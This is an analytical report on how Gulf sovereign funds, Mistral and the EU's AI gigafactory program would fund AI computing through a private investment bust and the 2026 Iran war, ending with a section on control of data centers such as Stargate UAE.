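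| Investor | Company | Purchase | Later value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mubadala | Anthropic | March 2024, $500 million | Share price up about tenfold by early 2026 |
| MGX | OpenAI | October 2024, at a company valuation of $157 billion; further purchases in 2026 | Company valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026 |
| Investors from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Oman | xAI | November 2024, at a valuation of $50 billion | $250 billion when SpaceX bought it in February 2026 |
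| Humain | xAI | January 2026, $3 billion for 1.2% | About the same when SpaceX bought it |
| MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority | Anthropic | After Anthropic began seeking Gulf money in 2025, amounts undisclosed | Unknown |
| A Public Investment Fund subsidiary | Mistral | June 2024, amount undisclosed | Unknown |
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | MiniMax (China) | January 2026, amount undisclosed | Unknown |

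Alexander's figure of 5.3% for Mubadala's first Anthropic stake needs correcting, because paying $500 million for 5.3% would value the whole company at only $9.4 billion. The 5.3% was probably the entire stake that the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling at the time, of which Mubadala bought part. If Mubadala kept all its shares, the tenfold rise made them worth about $5 billion by early 2026.

Gulf funds also own parts of the chipmakers Cerebras and Groq and of the data company Databricks. Alexander estimates that the funds' combined holdings in the major AI companies are worth tens of billions of dollars. Mubadala doesn't appear to have bought OpenAI shares directly. It signed an agreement with OpenAI on November 2, 2026, but *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a plan to use AI for investment analysis.

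The labs badly want this money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had objected on ethical grounds to working with undemocratic countries on AI, but in 2025 he wrote to his staff that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest, and that without it "it is substantially harder to stay on the frontier." He wrote this during a boom. In a bust, the funds could demand lower prices or better terms.

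OpenAI's latest funding round was a small test of how Gulf funds behave when other investors hesitate. In September 2026, the company planned to raise up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. By early October it was in talks with BlackRock and Abu Dhabi's MGX, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (2026). UAE funds had discussed contributing a combined total of up to $10 billion, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by the Thai news site RYT9 in *OpenAI เจรจากองทุน UAE* (2026).

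Investors then became more cautious about AI companies. By late October OpenAI had lowered its valuation to $1.25 trillion, with UAE investors and the American investment firm Coatue leading the round, according to Dina's *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (2026). On November 6 OpenAI closed the first $11 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026) names MGX and the Japanese investor SoftBank as participants. Up to $9 billion more might follow, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (2026).

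The same day, the Chinese news site TMTPost reported in *阿联酋投资者集团将成OpenAI新一轮融资最大投资方，软银和Coatue拟各投资数亿美元* that a UAE group including MGX would be the largest investor. The group had promised billions of dollars, while SoftBank and Coatue were each discussing hundreds of millions. So as private investors grew nervous, the Gulf's part in the round became more important, which fits the claim that Gulf money is less sensitive to market mood. However, the Gulf funds did not replace all the money others withheld. The round shrank from $30 billion to $20 billion at most, and OpenAI had to accept a lower valuation. Even $20 billion is far less than the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March, mostly from a large group of other investors.

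### How losses would reach the funds

A fall in the value of these stakes would not cost the funds cash immediately. Shares in an unlisted company have no daily price, so a fund usually values them at the price of the latest funding round and writes them down if a later round sets a lower price. Investor sentiment can change those values a lot without a bust. Reuters reported that some investors now value Anthropic's planned listing at about $1.5 trillion, down from earlier expectations of roughly $2 trillion. Once Anthropic and OpenAI list, the funds will see their gains and losses every trading day.

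Early buyers have more protection than recent ones. Suppose OpenAI's valuation fell by 80%, to $250 billion. The shares that MGX bought in October 2024 might still be worth roughly what it paid. The valuation would be 59% higher than it was then, but OpenAI has issued many new shares since, so each is a smaller part of the company. Shares bought in November 2026 would lose about 80%. Alexander expects Gulf investors to lose less in a crash than those who bought later at higher prices. That is true of their first purchases, but MGX has kept buying near the top, and Humain invested in xAI only a month before SpaceX took it over.

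Gulf funds could absorb losses on AI developers alone, but a bust that spread to the wider US stock market would do much more damage to Gulf finances. If the funds held $50 billion of shares in AI developers and those shares fell by 80%, they would lose $40 billion, less than 1% of the more than $5 trillion they manage. Public and private investors from Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the UAE held $860 billion of US shares in November 2025, according to Treasury data that Alexander cites. A 30% fall in those shares would cost them $258 billion, more than six times the loss on AI developers.

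The funds would also have less cash coming in. They finance new deals partly with dividends and the proceeds from selling older investments, and both tend to shrink in a slump. Mubadala and the American firm KKR recently sold CoolIT, which makes cooling systems for data centers, for $4.75 billion and reported a fifteenfold return in three years. They could not have expected such a price during an AI bust.

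MGX would suffer most, since its owners set it up to invest in AI and aim to build a $100 billion portfolio. It has also pledged tens of billions of dollars to American data centers through OpenAI's Stargate venture, which commits some of its future cash. After large losses, MGX could probably keep buying only if Mubadala and its other backers gave it more money, which they could afford to do. The Abu Dhabi Investment Authority, the emirate's largest fund, has around $1.2 trillion, and 1% of that is more than the $10 billion that UAE funds discussed putting into OpenAI.

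Losses might also lead the funds to buy more, either to rescue labs they partly owned or to take advantage of low prices. Alexander thinks Gulf funds would probably look for bargains after an AI crash, as they did when markets fell during the pandemic in 2020. They bought then even though oil prices had also collapsed. But prices recovered within months, so the episode is weak evidence of what the funds would do in a slump that lasted for years.

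### What the war did to oil income

The war with Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, has tested Gulf budgets more severely than a fall in AI shares would. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas normally passes. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Iraq and Kuwait together lost an estimated 6.7 million barrels a day of export capacity, according to *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies.

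The closure also pushed up prices, which helped any country that could still export. Alexander estimates that the closure blocked about a third of Saudi Arabia's crude exports. The kingdom could send the rest by other routes, so a 50% rise in the price would be enough to keep its crude revenue unchanged. Kuwait could not export any crude, so higher prices did not help it until the strait reopened. Iranian strikes disabled about a fifth of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas, and repairs will take at least three years.

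Higher prices largely offset Saudi Arabia's lower volumes and lifted its revenue above prewar estimates, as Martin (2026) reported in *Saudi Arabia sees deeper budget deficits ahead*. AGSI puts the government's expected revenue for 2026 at 3.8% above budget (about 44 billion riyals) and its spending at 9.4% above (about 123 billion). The deficit is therefore expected to be roughly 80 billion riyals larger than planned, at 245 billion riyals ($65 billion, or 4.9% of GDP).

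So the deficit grew mainly because of spending, not lost oil income. The government stockpiled essential goods when the war began and paid subsidies to support the economy. According to AGSI's *Saudi Fiscal Deficit To Be Larger Than Budgeted in 2026*, the finance ministry's main explanation was its commitment to Vision 2030, the kingdom's plan to diversify away from oil. This willingness to borrow for its economic program in a bad year is the strongest sign in the Saudi accounts that Riyadh might also keep paying for AI in a bust.

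It is less clear how long the government could keep borrowing. Its debt will reach 34.5% of GDP at the end of 2026 and 36% a year later, against a self-imposed ceiling of 40%. The four percentage points left after that are worth a little over 210 billion riyals, less than the 2026 deficit, so another year like 2026 would bring the debt close to the ceiling. The government could raise the ceiling, since 40% is low by international standards, but lenders would take the change into account.

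Saudi Arabia's 2027 budget includes a 31% rise in financing costs, according to MEED's *Saudi budget trims spending as debt costs climb* (2026). In Arab News' *Saudi Arabia has no need to tap reserves* (2026), the finance minister, Mohammed Aljadaan, says that about 90% of the debt carries fixed interest rates, that more than half of it costs less than 3%, and that the government has no need to draw on its reserves. Fixed rates protect the government from higher interest on its old debt, but it would still have to borrow at new rates to cover a shortfall.

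The budget would cut the deficit to 191 billion riyals in 2027, mainly by reducing spending 3%. AGSI warned in an October analysis that Saudi governments often plan such cuts and rarely achieve them. Defense is one reason to doubt this one. The kingdom is fighting the Houthis in Yemen, and on the day it approved the budget, its military coalition reported an attack on a tower in Riyadh's financial district. Military spending will rise by about 9 billion riyals in 2027, nearly as much as Aramco is paying into Humain.

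The UAE entered the war in much better financial shape. The International Monetary Fund had forecast UAE surpluses totaling $158 billion over five years. The war has made that forecast out of date, but Alexander thought in the spring that the UAE might still have a surplus in 2026. But a long conflict could shrink the UAE's economy by about 5% and Saudi Arabia's by 3%, according to a Goldman Sachs projection cited by CSIS. Abu Dhabi's advantage is that it could pay for AI from its savings in a year when its income fell short.

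### Whether oil and AI would fall together

Gulf states would be best able to keep funding their AI programs if oil income held up while private AI investment collapsed. The two are only loosely connected, because data centers run on electricity and little of the world's electricity comes from oil. Canceled data centers would therefore not directly reduce demand for crude by much. They might reduce demand for gas, which matters more to Qatar than to Saudi Arabia or Abu Dhabi.

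A bust could reduce oil revenue more by slowing the wider economy, as happened in the earlier busts that Aldasoro and colleagues studied. People and businesses use less oil when economies slow, and even a small fall in demand can lower the price sharply. AGSI infers from the budget that Saudi Arabia expects to pump about 10.3 million barrels a day in 2027. If the price were $10 a barrel lower, that output would be worth about $38 billion less a year. The effect on the budget would be smaller, because the kingdom uses some of the oil at home and Aramco would absorb part of the loss, but it could still easily exceed all the money Humain has raised.

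In a worse slump, where oil and AI crashed together, the Saudi government would run a larger deficit, Aramco would have less money, and there would be little chance of listing Humain on the stock market. The government would probably postpone data centers before cutting salaries or defense. Abu Dhabi would also lose income, but its funds could keep investing for several years.

Higher oil prices could also cause the AI bust. Expensive oil raises inflation, and central banks may respond by raising interest rates. Alexander warns that this could restrict the bond and private credit markets that pay for many American data centers. Gulf exporters would then be earning more just as American companies found it harder to borrow, which would be the best situation for a Gulf buyer, provided it could still ship its oil. With the Strait of Hormuz closed, Saudi Arabia would benefit more than its neighbors.

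Saudi Arabia's oil income during a bust would also depend on when the bust came. Saudi exports have recovered since September, but the fighting had not ended by early December. Alexander expects oil to stay expensive for some time after the strait reopens fully, because countries will need to refill their stockpiles. If the bust came in 2027, Saudi Arabia might therefore have rising exports and good prices. If it came after the stockpiles were full, when Gulf producers were pumping heavily to repair their budgets, oil could be cheap.

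### How firm the commitment is

Alexander makes the fullest published case that the Gulf will keep its advantages. The wealthier states' reserves are far larger than any likely loss from the war, and their funds can keep making deals without new government money. By the spring of 2026, no Gulf state had announced that it was canceling a domestic AI project because of the war. Three weeks after the first Iranian strikes, MGX confirmed that it would join OpenAI's March funding round.

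Gulf governments also have uses for AI that don't depend on share prices. They employ many foreign workers and would like to need fewer. By its own estimate, Aramco gained $1.8 billion from AI in 2024, through uses such as mapping oil reservoirs. This suggests that Aramco, one of Humain's owners, would also be a steady customer. These uses give a government reason to run data centers and adapt existing models, but they don't require training a frontier model.

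Alexander credits much of the region's progress to a few powerful leaders who can decide quickly. Kuwait has similar wealth but lagged behind because its government focused less on AI. Alexander acknowledges that concentrated power can also lead to wasteful projects and sudden reversals. In Abu Dhabi, a brother of the ruler founded G42. If he and a few others lost interest, no parliament or outside shareholder would probably stop them from moving the money elsewhere.

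In the CSIS commentary, Farsakh explains why Gulf states might stop paying. He argues that since Iran attacked American data centers on their soil, Gulf rulers have begun to ask whether their ties with Washington protected them or made them targets. If they decide the partnership is too dangerous, he writes, their investment will slow down or go elsewhere. But he later says the Gulf is unlikely to redirect its technology investment, and he expects governments to seek more independence within the partnership. His evidence supports a change in the terms of the partnership better than it supports a withdrawal.

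The figures cited can make Gulf commitments look firmer than they are. CSIS reports that Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE had committed about $2.5 trillion to technology investments linked to the United States. Alexander puts the capital that left all six Gulf monarchies in 2024, for every purpose, at $313 billion. At that rate, the three states would need at least eight years to deliver $2.5 trillion, even if they invested in nothing else abroad. They will almost certainly deliver less than they committed, whether or not there is a bust.

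If Gulf leaders became warier of the United States, their own AI programs might benefit. Abu Dhabi could redirect money that MGX now puts into OpenAI or American data centers to G42, and so spend more on its own AI even if its total spending fell. So far, though, it has mostly put its largest reported investments into American AI, and a bust that made American labs cheap would give it another reason to buy them.

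## Whether European public money could replace private capital

No EU country has a state investor with anything like Abu Dhabi's savings. Public money for AI in the EU comes in smaller amounts, usually on condition that private investors put in more. Mistral could probably survive a private investment bust on the €3 billion it raised in September 2026, but it would have to shelve most of the data centers it has announced. The EU's gigafactories are more exposed because private companies are supposed to pay two thirds of the cost, and under the current rules the EU's contribution falls when theirs does.

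### Who paid for Mistral's September round

Mistral sold the new shares at a valuation of more than €21 billion, so they amount to about 14% of the company. The round was the largest equity round a European technology company had ever completed, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung Electronics led it, and the co-leads were PSG Equity, a private investment firm that already owned shares, and the publicly backed Scaleup Europe Fund.

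Mistral named 23 investors. Three are public or publicly seeded: the Scaleup Europe Fund, the French investment bank Bpifrance and the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg, which had not invested before. A fourth, Belfius, is a Belgian bank that the state took over in 2011. The other 19 are private and include BlackRock, Advent, Nvidia, the chip-equipment maker ASML and several American venture capital firms. Mistral did not disclose what any of them paid, so outsiders can't calculate the public share. Private money probably made up most of the €3 billion, because lead investors usually pay the most and two of the three leads were private.

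The Scaleup Europe Fund is the newest of the public sources and potentially the largest. The European Commission set it up so that Europe's biggest technology companies would not have to raise money abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). In May 2026 the investment firm EQT won the job of managing the fund, which has roughly €5 billion. If Mistral needed another €3 billion during a bust and private investors stayed away, the fund would have to put about 60% of its money into one company. The fund could more plausibly finance a small emergency round.

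In an AI bust, several of Mistral's private backers would be short of money at the same time as Mistral. Samsung makes chips and memory, and ASML, which led the previous round in September 2025, makes the machines that print advanced chips. Both profit from AI spending, as Nvidia does. If Mistral's valuation fell back to the previous round's €11.7 billion, everyone who bought in September 2026 would lose about 44%, and the Commission would have to explain a large early loss on a fund meant to prove that Europe can finance its own companies.

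### Mistral's loans and customers

The technology site Vucense put Mistral's annualized revenue at $400 million in February 2026, up from $20 million a year earlier. This figure projects current sales over a full year, so Mistral had not yet earned $400 million in any twelve months. The company has more than 125 large business customers, including Airbus and HSBC. Their subscriptions don't depend directly on AI investors, but companies cut software spending in recessions.

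Mistral has also borrowed $830 million from seven banks for a data center at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, with 13,800 Nvidia GB300 chips and 44 megawatts of power. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the lenders, describes the loan as Europe's first limited-recourse financing of AI chips, which means the lenders' claim is mainly on the project and its income, with little or no claim on the rest of the company. If the data center failed, Mistral might therefore survive. The banks would be left with about $60,000 of debt for each chip, in a market full of used chips, and would be slow to make another loan of this kind. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* describes the debt as a risk for the company and its banks, because Mistral is unlikely to make a profit soon.

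The law firm Gide, which advised Mistral, says Mistral will make some of the site's capacity available to Nvidia. This makes Nvidia a supplier, shareholder and customer of Mistral, a circular arrangement it also has with American labs.

Mistral gained a much larger customer in July 2026, when Microsoft agreed to buy access to computing that Mistral will build in Europe. Reports call the contract "multibillion", but the companies have not published its value, length, sites or schedule. BTW Media concludes that the commitment is material but too vague to support a revenue forecast. Microsoft could afford to honor it in a bust, since it was still generating free cash when its main rivals were not. But a bust would also leave Microsoft with idle data centers of its own, which would give it good reason to renegotiate.

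In August, Mistral began selling what it calls European Compute Units. Customers commit money now for access to computing that Mistral has yet to build. They sign up for about five years and cannot leave early, according to The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built*. Enterprise DNA's *Mistral locks five European anchor customers into a 1GW sovereign-compute build* lists the first five buyers as ASML, the shipping company CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. These commitments would be valuable in a slump because all of these buyers except ASML earn their money outside AI.

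Later that month Mistral and Humain announced a collaboration "in the hundreds of millions of Euros". They plan to develop models for cybersecurity, voice and Arabic, and to sell AI to regulated industries in Saudi Arabia. Mistral AI's *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) does not specify who will pay whom, and Mistral has promised only to "explore" using Humain's data centers. Saudi money could in principle support Mistral when private investors would not. But Humain is itself looking for outside capital, and an agreement this loose would be easy to drop.

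The French state supports Mistral as a shareholder through Bpifrance, a lender through Bpifrance and La Banque Postale, and a buyer of computing through Caisse des Dépôts. In December 2025 the armed forces ministry also awarded Mistral a framework agreement that gives the military and related public bodies access to its AI tools, according to Sacra's *Mistral Joins Europe's Sovereign AI Stack*. Luxembourg's government was a partner for a year before it became a shareholder. Mistral's state support therefore goes beyond shareholdings, but none of the known amounts would replace its private income.

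| Source of money | Size | Who pays | Likely effect of a private bust |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 share sale | €3 billion | Probably mostly private investors | Mistral keeps the cash but would struggle to repeat the round |
| Data center loan | $830 million | Five private banks, two public ones | The loan continues, but new loans become scarce |
| Microsoft contract | Billions, exact value undisclosed | Private customer | Microsoft can pay but may renegotiate |
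| European Compute Units | Undisclosed | Four companies and a state institution | Five-year contracts provide some protection |
| Humain collaboration | Hundreds of millions of euros | Unclear | Either side could let it lapse |
| French armed forces | Undisclosed | Public customer | Probably continues |

Mistral wants 200 megawatts of capacity by the end of 2027 and up to a gigawatt by 2030. At Alexander's estimate of $10 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, going from 44 to 200 megawatts would cost between $1.6 billion and $3.1 billion. The September round brought in about $3.4 billion, so Mistral could just about reach the 2027 target without new investors if it spent little on anything else. Going from 44 megawatts to a gigawatt would cost between $9.6 billion and $19.1 billion, and the loan for the Paris site, at about $19 million per megawatt, suggests the upper end of that range. No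 public investor in Mistral has offered sums like these, so without private credit Mistral would almost certainly have to delay the gigawatt.

### Whether Mistral is becoming an infrastructure company

Mistral became known for its models, but most of its big contracts in the summer of 2026 were for computing. *IT Trends & Tips for Users*, from the German IT site Fame Systems, compares the Compute Units to long-term infrastructure financing and sees parallels with how Nvidia and OpenAI do business. It objects that buyers commit for years to a single provider and to capacity whose size and availability are unsettled. BTW Media worries that the Microsoft contract gives large partners too much bargaining power.

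Mistral's account of its strategy partly supports the view that it is moving away from model building. In its September announcement, Mistral says the race to build the most powerful model belongs to the "first wave" of generative AI, and argues that customers now care more about controlling the AI they use. A company with this view could do well by renting out computing power and offering adequate models with it.

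Mistral replies that it needs the data centers for its models. Its chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, told an audience that computing was becoming scarce and that Mistral was building "to secure compute capacity not only for ourselves but also for our customers", VentureBeat reported. The September announcement also lists frontier research first among the uses of the new money. The data centers can serve both Mistral's models and its customers, since training needs large amounts of computing in bursts and selling the rest helps pay for it.

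The reply is stronger in a boom than in a bust, when computing would no longer be scarce. Mistral could then rent chips for less than its own had cost, and so could its customers once their contracts ran out. The Compute Units would partly protect Mistral for about five years. After a bust, Mistral might have steady rental income but a smaller research budget, in which case it would survive without getting closer to the frontier.

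### How the gigafactory money works

The EU's gigafactories have a different weakness in that none exists yet. On July 30, 2026, the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) asked for bids to build up to seven, four medium-sized and three large. EuroHPC is an EU body that buys supercomputers with money from the EU and participating countries.

Companies, public bodies and investors must first form a consortium. Its coordinator must be based in the EU and under European control, but other members can come from any OECD country and from some other partner countries. At a preliminary briefing for bidders in June, EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), officials also asked for average annual sales of more than €200 million and recent experience of building and running an AI data center of at least 5 megawatts. A young company could therefore join a bid but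 would need established partners.

The government of the host country must then promise its share of the public money. By late July, 18 member states, including France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Poland, had signed an agreement to buy computing jointly with EuroHPC, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026). Luxembourg, which later bought shares in Mistral, had not signed.

The consortium then builds the site at its own expense and has up to 18 months to get it running. EuroHPC pays nothing until it has accepted the finished site, then pays each quarter for the computing delivered. The EU and the governments are thus promising to be customers. The regulation behind the program also allowed them to help pay for construction, but the tender uses guaranteed purchases instead, as the think tank Open Future explains in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories*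 (2026). Bidders can show a bank this promise when they seek a loan, but they still have to raise the money for chips themselves.

In a second phase, the consortium expands the site to full size with money from the EU budget that begins in 2028. The table combines the minimum sizes from the June briefing with the maximum public payments per site. Processor numbers are in H100-equivalents.

| | Medium site | Large site | All seven sites |
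|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum size at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| Minimum size after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| EU money, expansion | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |
| Matching money from member states | €500 million | €1 billion | €5 billion |
| Total public money | €1 billion | €2 billion | €10 billion |

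Private investors are supposed to add about €20 billion to the €10 billion in public money, for a total of €30 billion. The EU has committed only €1 billion, for the first phase, although Associated Press' *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) describes the full public €10 billion as on offer. Member states are to match that €1 billion. The EU's other €4 billion depends on a budget that governments have yet to agree on, according to Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026). The firm EU money and its national match total €2 billion (about $2.3 billion), or 0.3% of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend in 2026.

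### Delays and bids so far

Bids were originally due on November 12, 2026. EuroHPC later moved the deadline for large sites to December 3, and on November 5 it gave bidders for medium sites until February 4, 2027. According to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026), the extension gives member states time to finish their budget procedures. Anyone who had already started or submitted a bid had to redo it through a new link.

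In June, EuroHPC expected to need about seven weeks to evaluate bids. On that schedule, it could choose the large sites in late January 2027 and the medium ones in late March. If the consortia then took the full 18 months, the sites would open in the second half of 2028 and the expansions in 2029. EuroHPC had awarded no contracts by early December.

Several groups have announced that they will bid. Nokia, the telecommunications company Telia, the battery maker Skeleton and two companies that rent out AI computing, Nscale and Verda, want to link sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Stan's *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (2026). They had not chosen the Swedish site by mid-November. Portugal is backing a bid at the port of Sines with up to €200 million for computing time, which EuroHPC would match. German investors are interested but worried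 about bureaucracy, according to the head of the Portuguese-German chamber of commerce, quoted in the Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). In Germany, the cloud company Polarise (2026) intends to join a consortium.

A bust would hit the members of the Nordic-Baltic bidding group unevenly. Nokia and Telia have large businesses outside AI and could keep their promises if they wanted to. Nscale and Verda earn their money from the boom, and they would supply the group's platforms for training and running models.

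### If the private two thirds did not arrive

A consortium that raises less private money can draw less public money, because public contributions are capped as a share of what a site spends on its computing infrastructure. *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) limits the EU's contribution to 17% of that spending. Member states must at least match the EU's contribution, and the consortium pays the rest, along with all the running costs. EuroHPC's June briefing limited the combined public share to a third.

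Suppose the public side always pays the full third, and the average site costs €4.3 billion (€30 billion divided by seven).

| Private money raised | Most the public side could add | Total | Full-size sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €10 billion | €30 billion | 7 |
| €10 billion | €5 billion | €15 billion | 3 |
| €5 billion | €2.5 billion | €7.5 billion | 1 |
| Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | 0 |

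If governments removed the limit and spent the whole €10 billion without private partners, they could build two average sites. The €2 billion for the first phase would cover less than half the cost of one.

The first phase might still go ahead in a bust, because it needs much less private money. If the public side paid a third of the cost, €2 billion of public money would require about €4 billion of private money, spread over seven consortia and two years. The private share is only a little more than Mistral raised in one round. But because EuroHPC pays in arrears, the consortia would have to find the whole €6 billion before the sites opened.

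A medium site would receive €200 million of public money for its first phase, against a construction cost of about €600 million. Spread over five years, which EuroHPC gave as the normal maximum for a contract, the public money comes to €40 million a year. It would leave two thirds of the construction cost uncovered, before interest and electricity. Electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States and China, according to a Commission report cited by Associated Press. A bank would therefore look closely at the site's other customers. In a slump, the operator would have to sell the rest of its computing while American companies were offering idle capacity cheaply.

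EuroHPC's rules allow bidders to fill some of that space with hyperscalers as early "anchor customers". Open Future objects that a program for European independence would then rely on the companies whose dominance it is meant to reduce. The industry association EAIF (2026) made a similar complaint in March and asked the EU to reserve the computing capacity for European users. The greater problem for a lender is that hyperscalers would need this extra capacity least in a bust.

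If a bust halved the price of chips and buildings, the seven sites would cost €15 billion, and private investors would have to find €10 billion instead of €20 billion. Consortia that had won contracts but not yet ordered chips would benefit most. They would also have a buyer locked in, because bidders quote a price for computing that covers the entire contract. Unless EuroHPC renegotiated, taxpayers would pay boom prices for computing that had become cheap.

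The most likely result is a smaller program that mostly stops after the first phase. Some consortia would open with 25,000 or 40,000 H100-equivalents and postpone expansion until markets improved. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) describes the plan as a bet that state money can attract private capital. The EU made that bet when private capital was abundant and has published no plan for what to do if that capital disappears.

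### Whether a bust would free up public money

Politicians might respond to a bust by spending more, because the case for public spending would then be about as strong as it could be. While private investors are building data centers, a finance minister can reasonably ask why the state should build them too, but that objection disappears if the investors leave. European leaders already worry that foreign governments could use Europe's dependence on foreign technology against it, and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice president for technology, calls access to gigafactory-scale computing "a strategic necessity". A bust would also make equipment cheaper and could bankrupt European companies that governments want to keep.

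European governments would find it easier to justify replacing private capital than to fund it. Even during the boom, they have had trouble committing their share on time. The regulation required them to commit before the call opened. In March, EAIF warned that the timetable would be difficult for countries that had already set their 2026 budgets. By June, EuroHPC was planning to accept provisional figures at the opening and firm ones six weeks before the deadline, and in November it moved the deadline. A recession would make funding harder because tax income falls and unemployment costs rise, while EU rules normally require governments to keep deficits below 3% of GDP.

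The EU's own budget is even less flexible. It has to balance each year, and all 27 governments must agree on the long-term budget that would supply the missing €4 billion. The regulation let countries pay with leftover money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund, but only if they transferred it by August 31, 2026, so that source has closed. If the Commission proposed it, the Council could raise the 17% limit after consulting the European Parliament. The current rules took effect 11 months after the Commission announced the gigafactories, and the call for bids opened six months later. At this speed, public money to replace private capital would arrive after the best bargains had gone.

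EU state aid law is a separate obstacle. It restricts governments from favoring particular companies in ways that distort competition, unless the Commission approves. Buying computing at a competitive price through an open tender usually doesn't count as aid, so governments could buy more without much legal trouble, as long as they needed it. Covering the missing two thirds of a consortium's funding would almost certainly need approval, because customers don't ordinarily pay to build their suppliers' facilities.

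The same law would make it harder to rescue Mistral. A public bank can normally buy shares without giving aid if private investors buy at the same time and on the same terms. This probably covers Bpifrance's part in the September round, where private firms bought at the same valuation. In a bust, there might be no private investors to set the price. France would then have to show that a sensible private investor would have made the same deal, or ask the Commission to approve the money as aid. Rescue aid for a failing company generally requires a restructuring plan, which might mean cutting the research that makes Mistral worth rescuing.

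The EU has relaxed these rules in emergencies. In spring 2020 the Commission loosened state aid rules within weeks of the pandemic's arrival, and by July governments had agreed to borrow jointly for the recovery fund. An AI crash confined to the technology industry would hardly count as an emergency on that scale. If the crash also hurt banks and employment, governments might well get the same freedom to spend, but AI developers would have to compete with everyone else for the money.

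Even if the public money came, it would not all go to developers of leading models. The EU's access to each gigafactory is proportional to what it pays, so it would get 17% of the computing for paying 17% of the cost. That would be about 37,000 H100-equivalents when all seven sites open at their minimum sizes. Public bodies, small companies and researchers on EU-funded projects get free access from this share. The regulation also allows EuroHPC to award free time by competition to European projects that develop open frontier models, and Mistral could enter. Even if Mistral won the EU's entire share, it would have to work with chips spread across at least seven countries.

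## Who controls the chips and data centers

After a private bust, Gulf governments could own far more compute than they do now and still have little say over its use. American companies have first claim on the capacity of the region's largest project, and the US government decides who may import the chips. EU countries can buy chips without US government approval, but they rely on the same American suppliers.

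Control over compute comes in four kinds. The owner of the chips can sell them and takes the loss if they stand idle. The operator runs the site. Whoever has the right to use the capacity, usually a tenant, decides which models to train or run on it. A supplier or a government may also be able to cut off new chips. A bust would shift ownership most easily, since buyers with cash could buy out owners who are short of it. The right to use the chips would change hands only if tenants defaulted or gave up their leases, and the US government would keep its licensing powers.

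### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a 1-gigawatt cluster inside a planned 5-gigawatt campus, which the American and Emirati presidents unveiled in Abu Dhabi in May 2025. G42's data center subsidiary, Khazna, is building the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. G42 (2025) says it is building the cluster for OpenAI. The entry *OpenAI Stargate UAE* in the research group Epoch AI's directory of large data centers lists G42 as the likely owner of the chips and OpenAI as their user. The table compares Stargate UAE with two smaller sites, an expansion that Humain plans in Saudi Arabia and Mistral's data center near Paris.

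| Site | Owns the chips | Operates the site | May use the capacity | Can cut off new chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | Probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle | OpenAI | Nvidia and the US government |
| Humain's 84-megawatt expansion | Probably Humain | Probably Humain | An unnamed US customer for 50 megawatts | Nvidia and the US government |
| Mistral's site near Paris | Mistral, which borrowed from seven banks | Mistral | Mistral and its customers, including Nvidia | Nvidia and the US government |

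The two governments also reserved the Abu Dhabi campus's compute for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, and promised stricter checks on customers' identities, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). An Emirati lab that wanted to train a model there would therefore probably have to rent from an approved provider, such as G42's cloud subsidiary Core42.

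Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 megawatts will hold about 253,000 H100-equivalents and the full gigawatt about 2 million, most likely by January 2028. The first phase alone would have more compute than all seven EU gigafactories at their minimum opening size of 220,000. The later 800 megawatts would have about 75% more compute per megawatt than the first 200, presumably because Epoch AI expects G42 to install newer chips.

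The first phase of Stargate UAE is late by at least one official schedule. In December 2025 Mubadala's chief executive, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, promised it for the third quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025). In late October 2026 G42 still expected to open it that year but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services*. Epoch AI's entry, updated on November 18, lists no capacity in operation. Apparently, no one had announced an opening by early December.

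Epoch AI can't settle the matter with satellite images, because its latest one dates from November 2025. It shows two partly built buildings and no clear start on any others. Epoch AI projected that both would be running by December 1, 2026, after comparing them with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year late. The 2028 date is even less certain. It assumes that G42 would start eight more buildings soon after the image was taken and finish each in about a year and a half, but the war with Iran began three months after the image.

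### How Washington licenses chips for the Gulf

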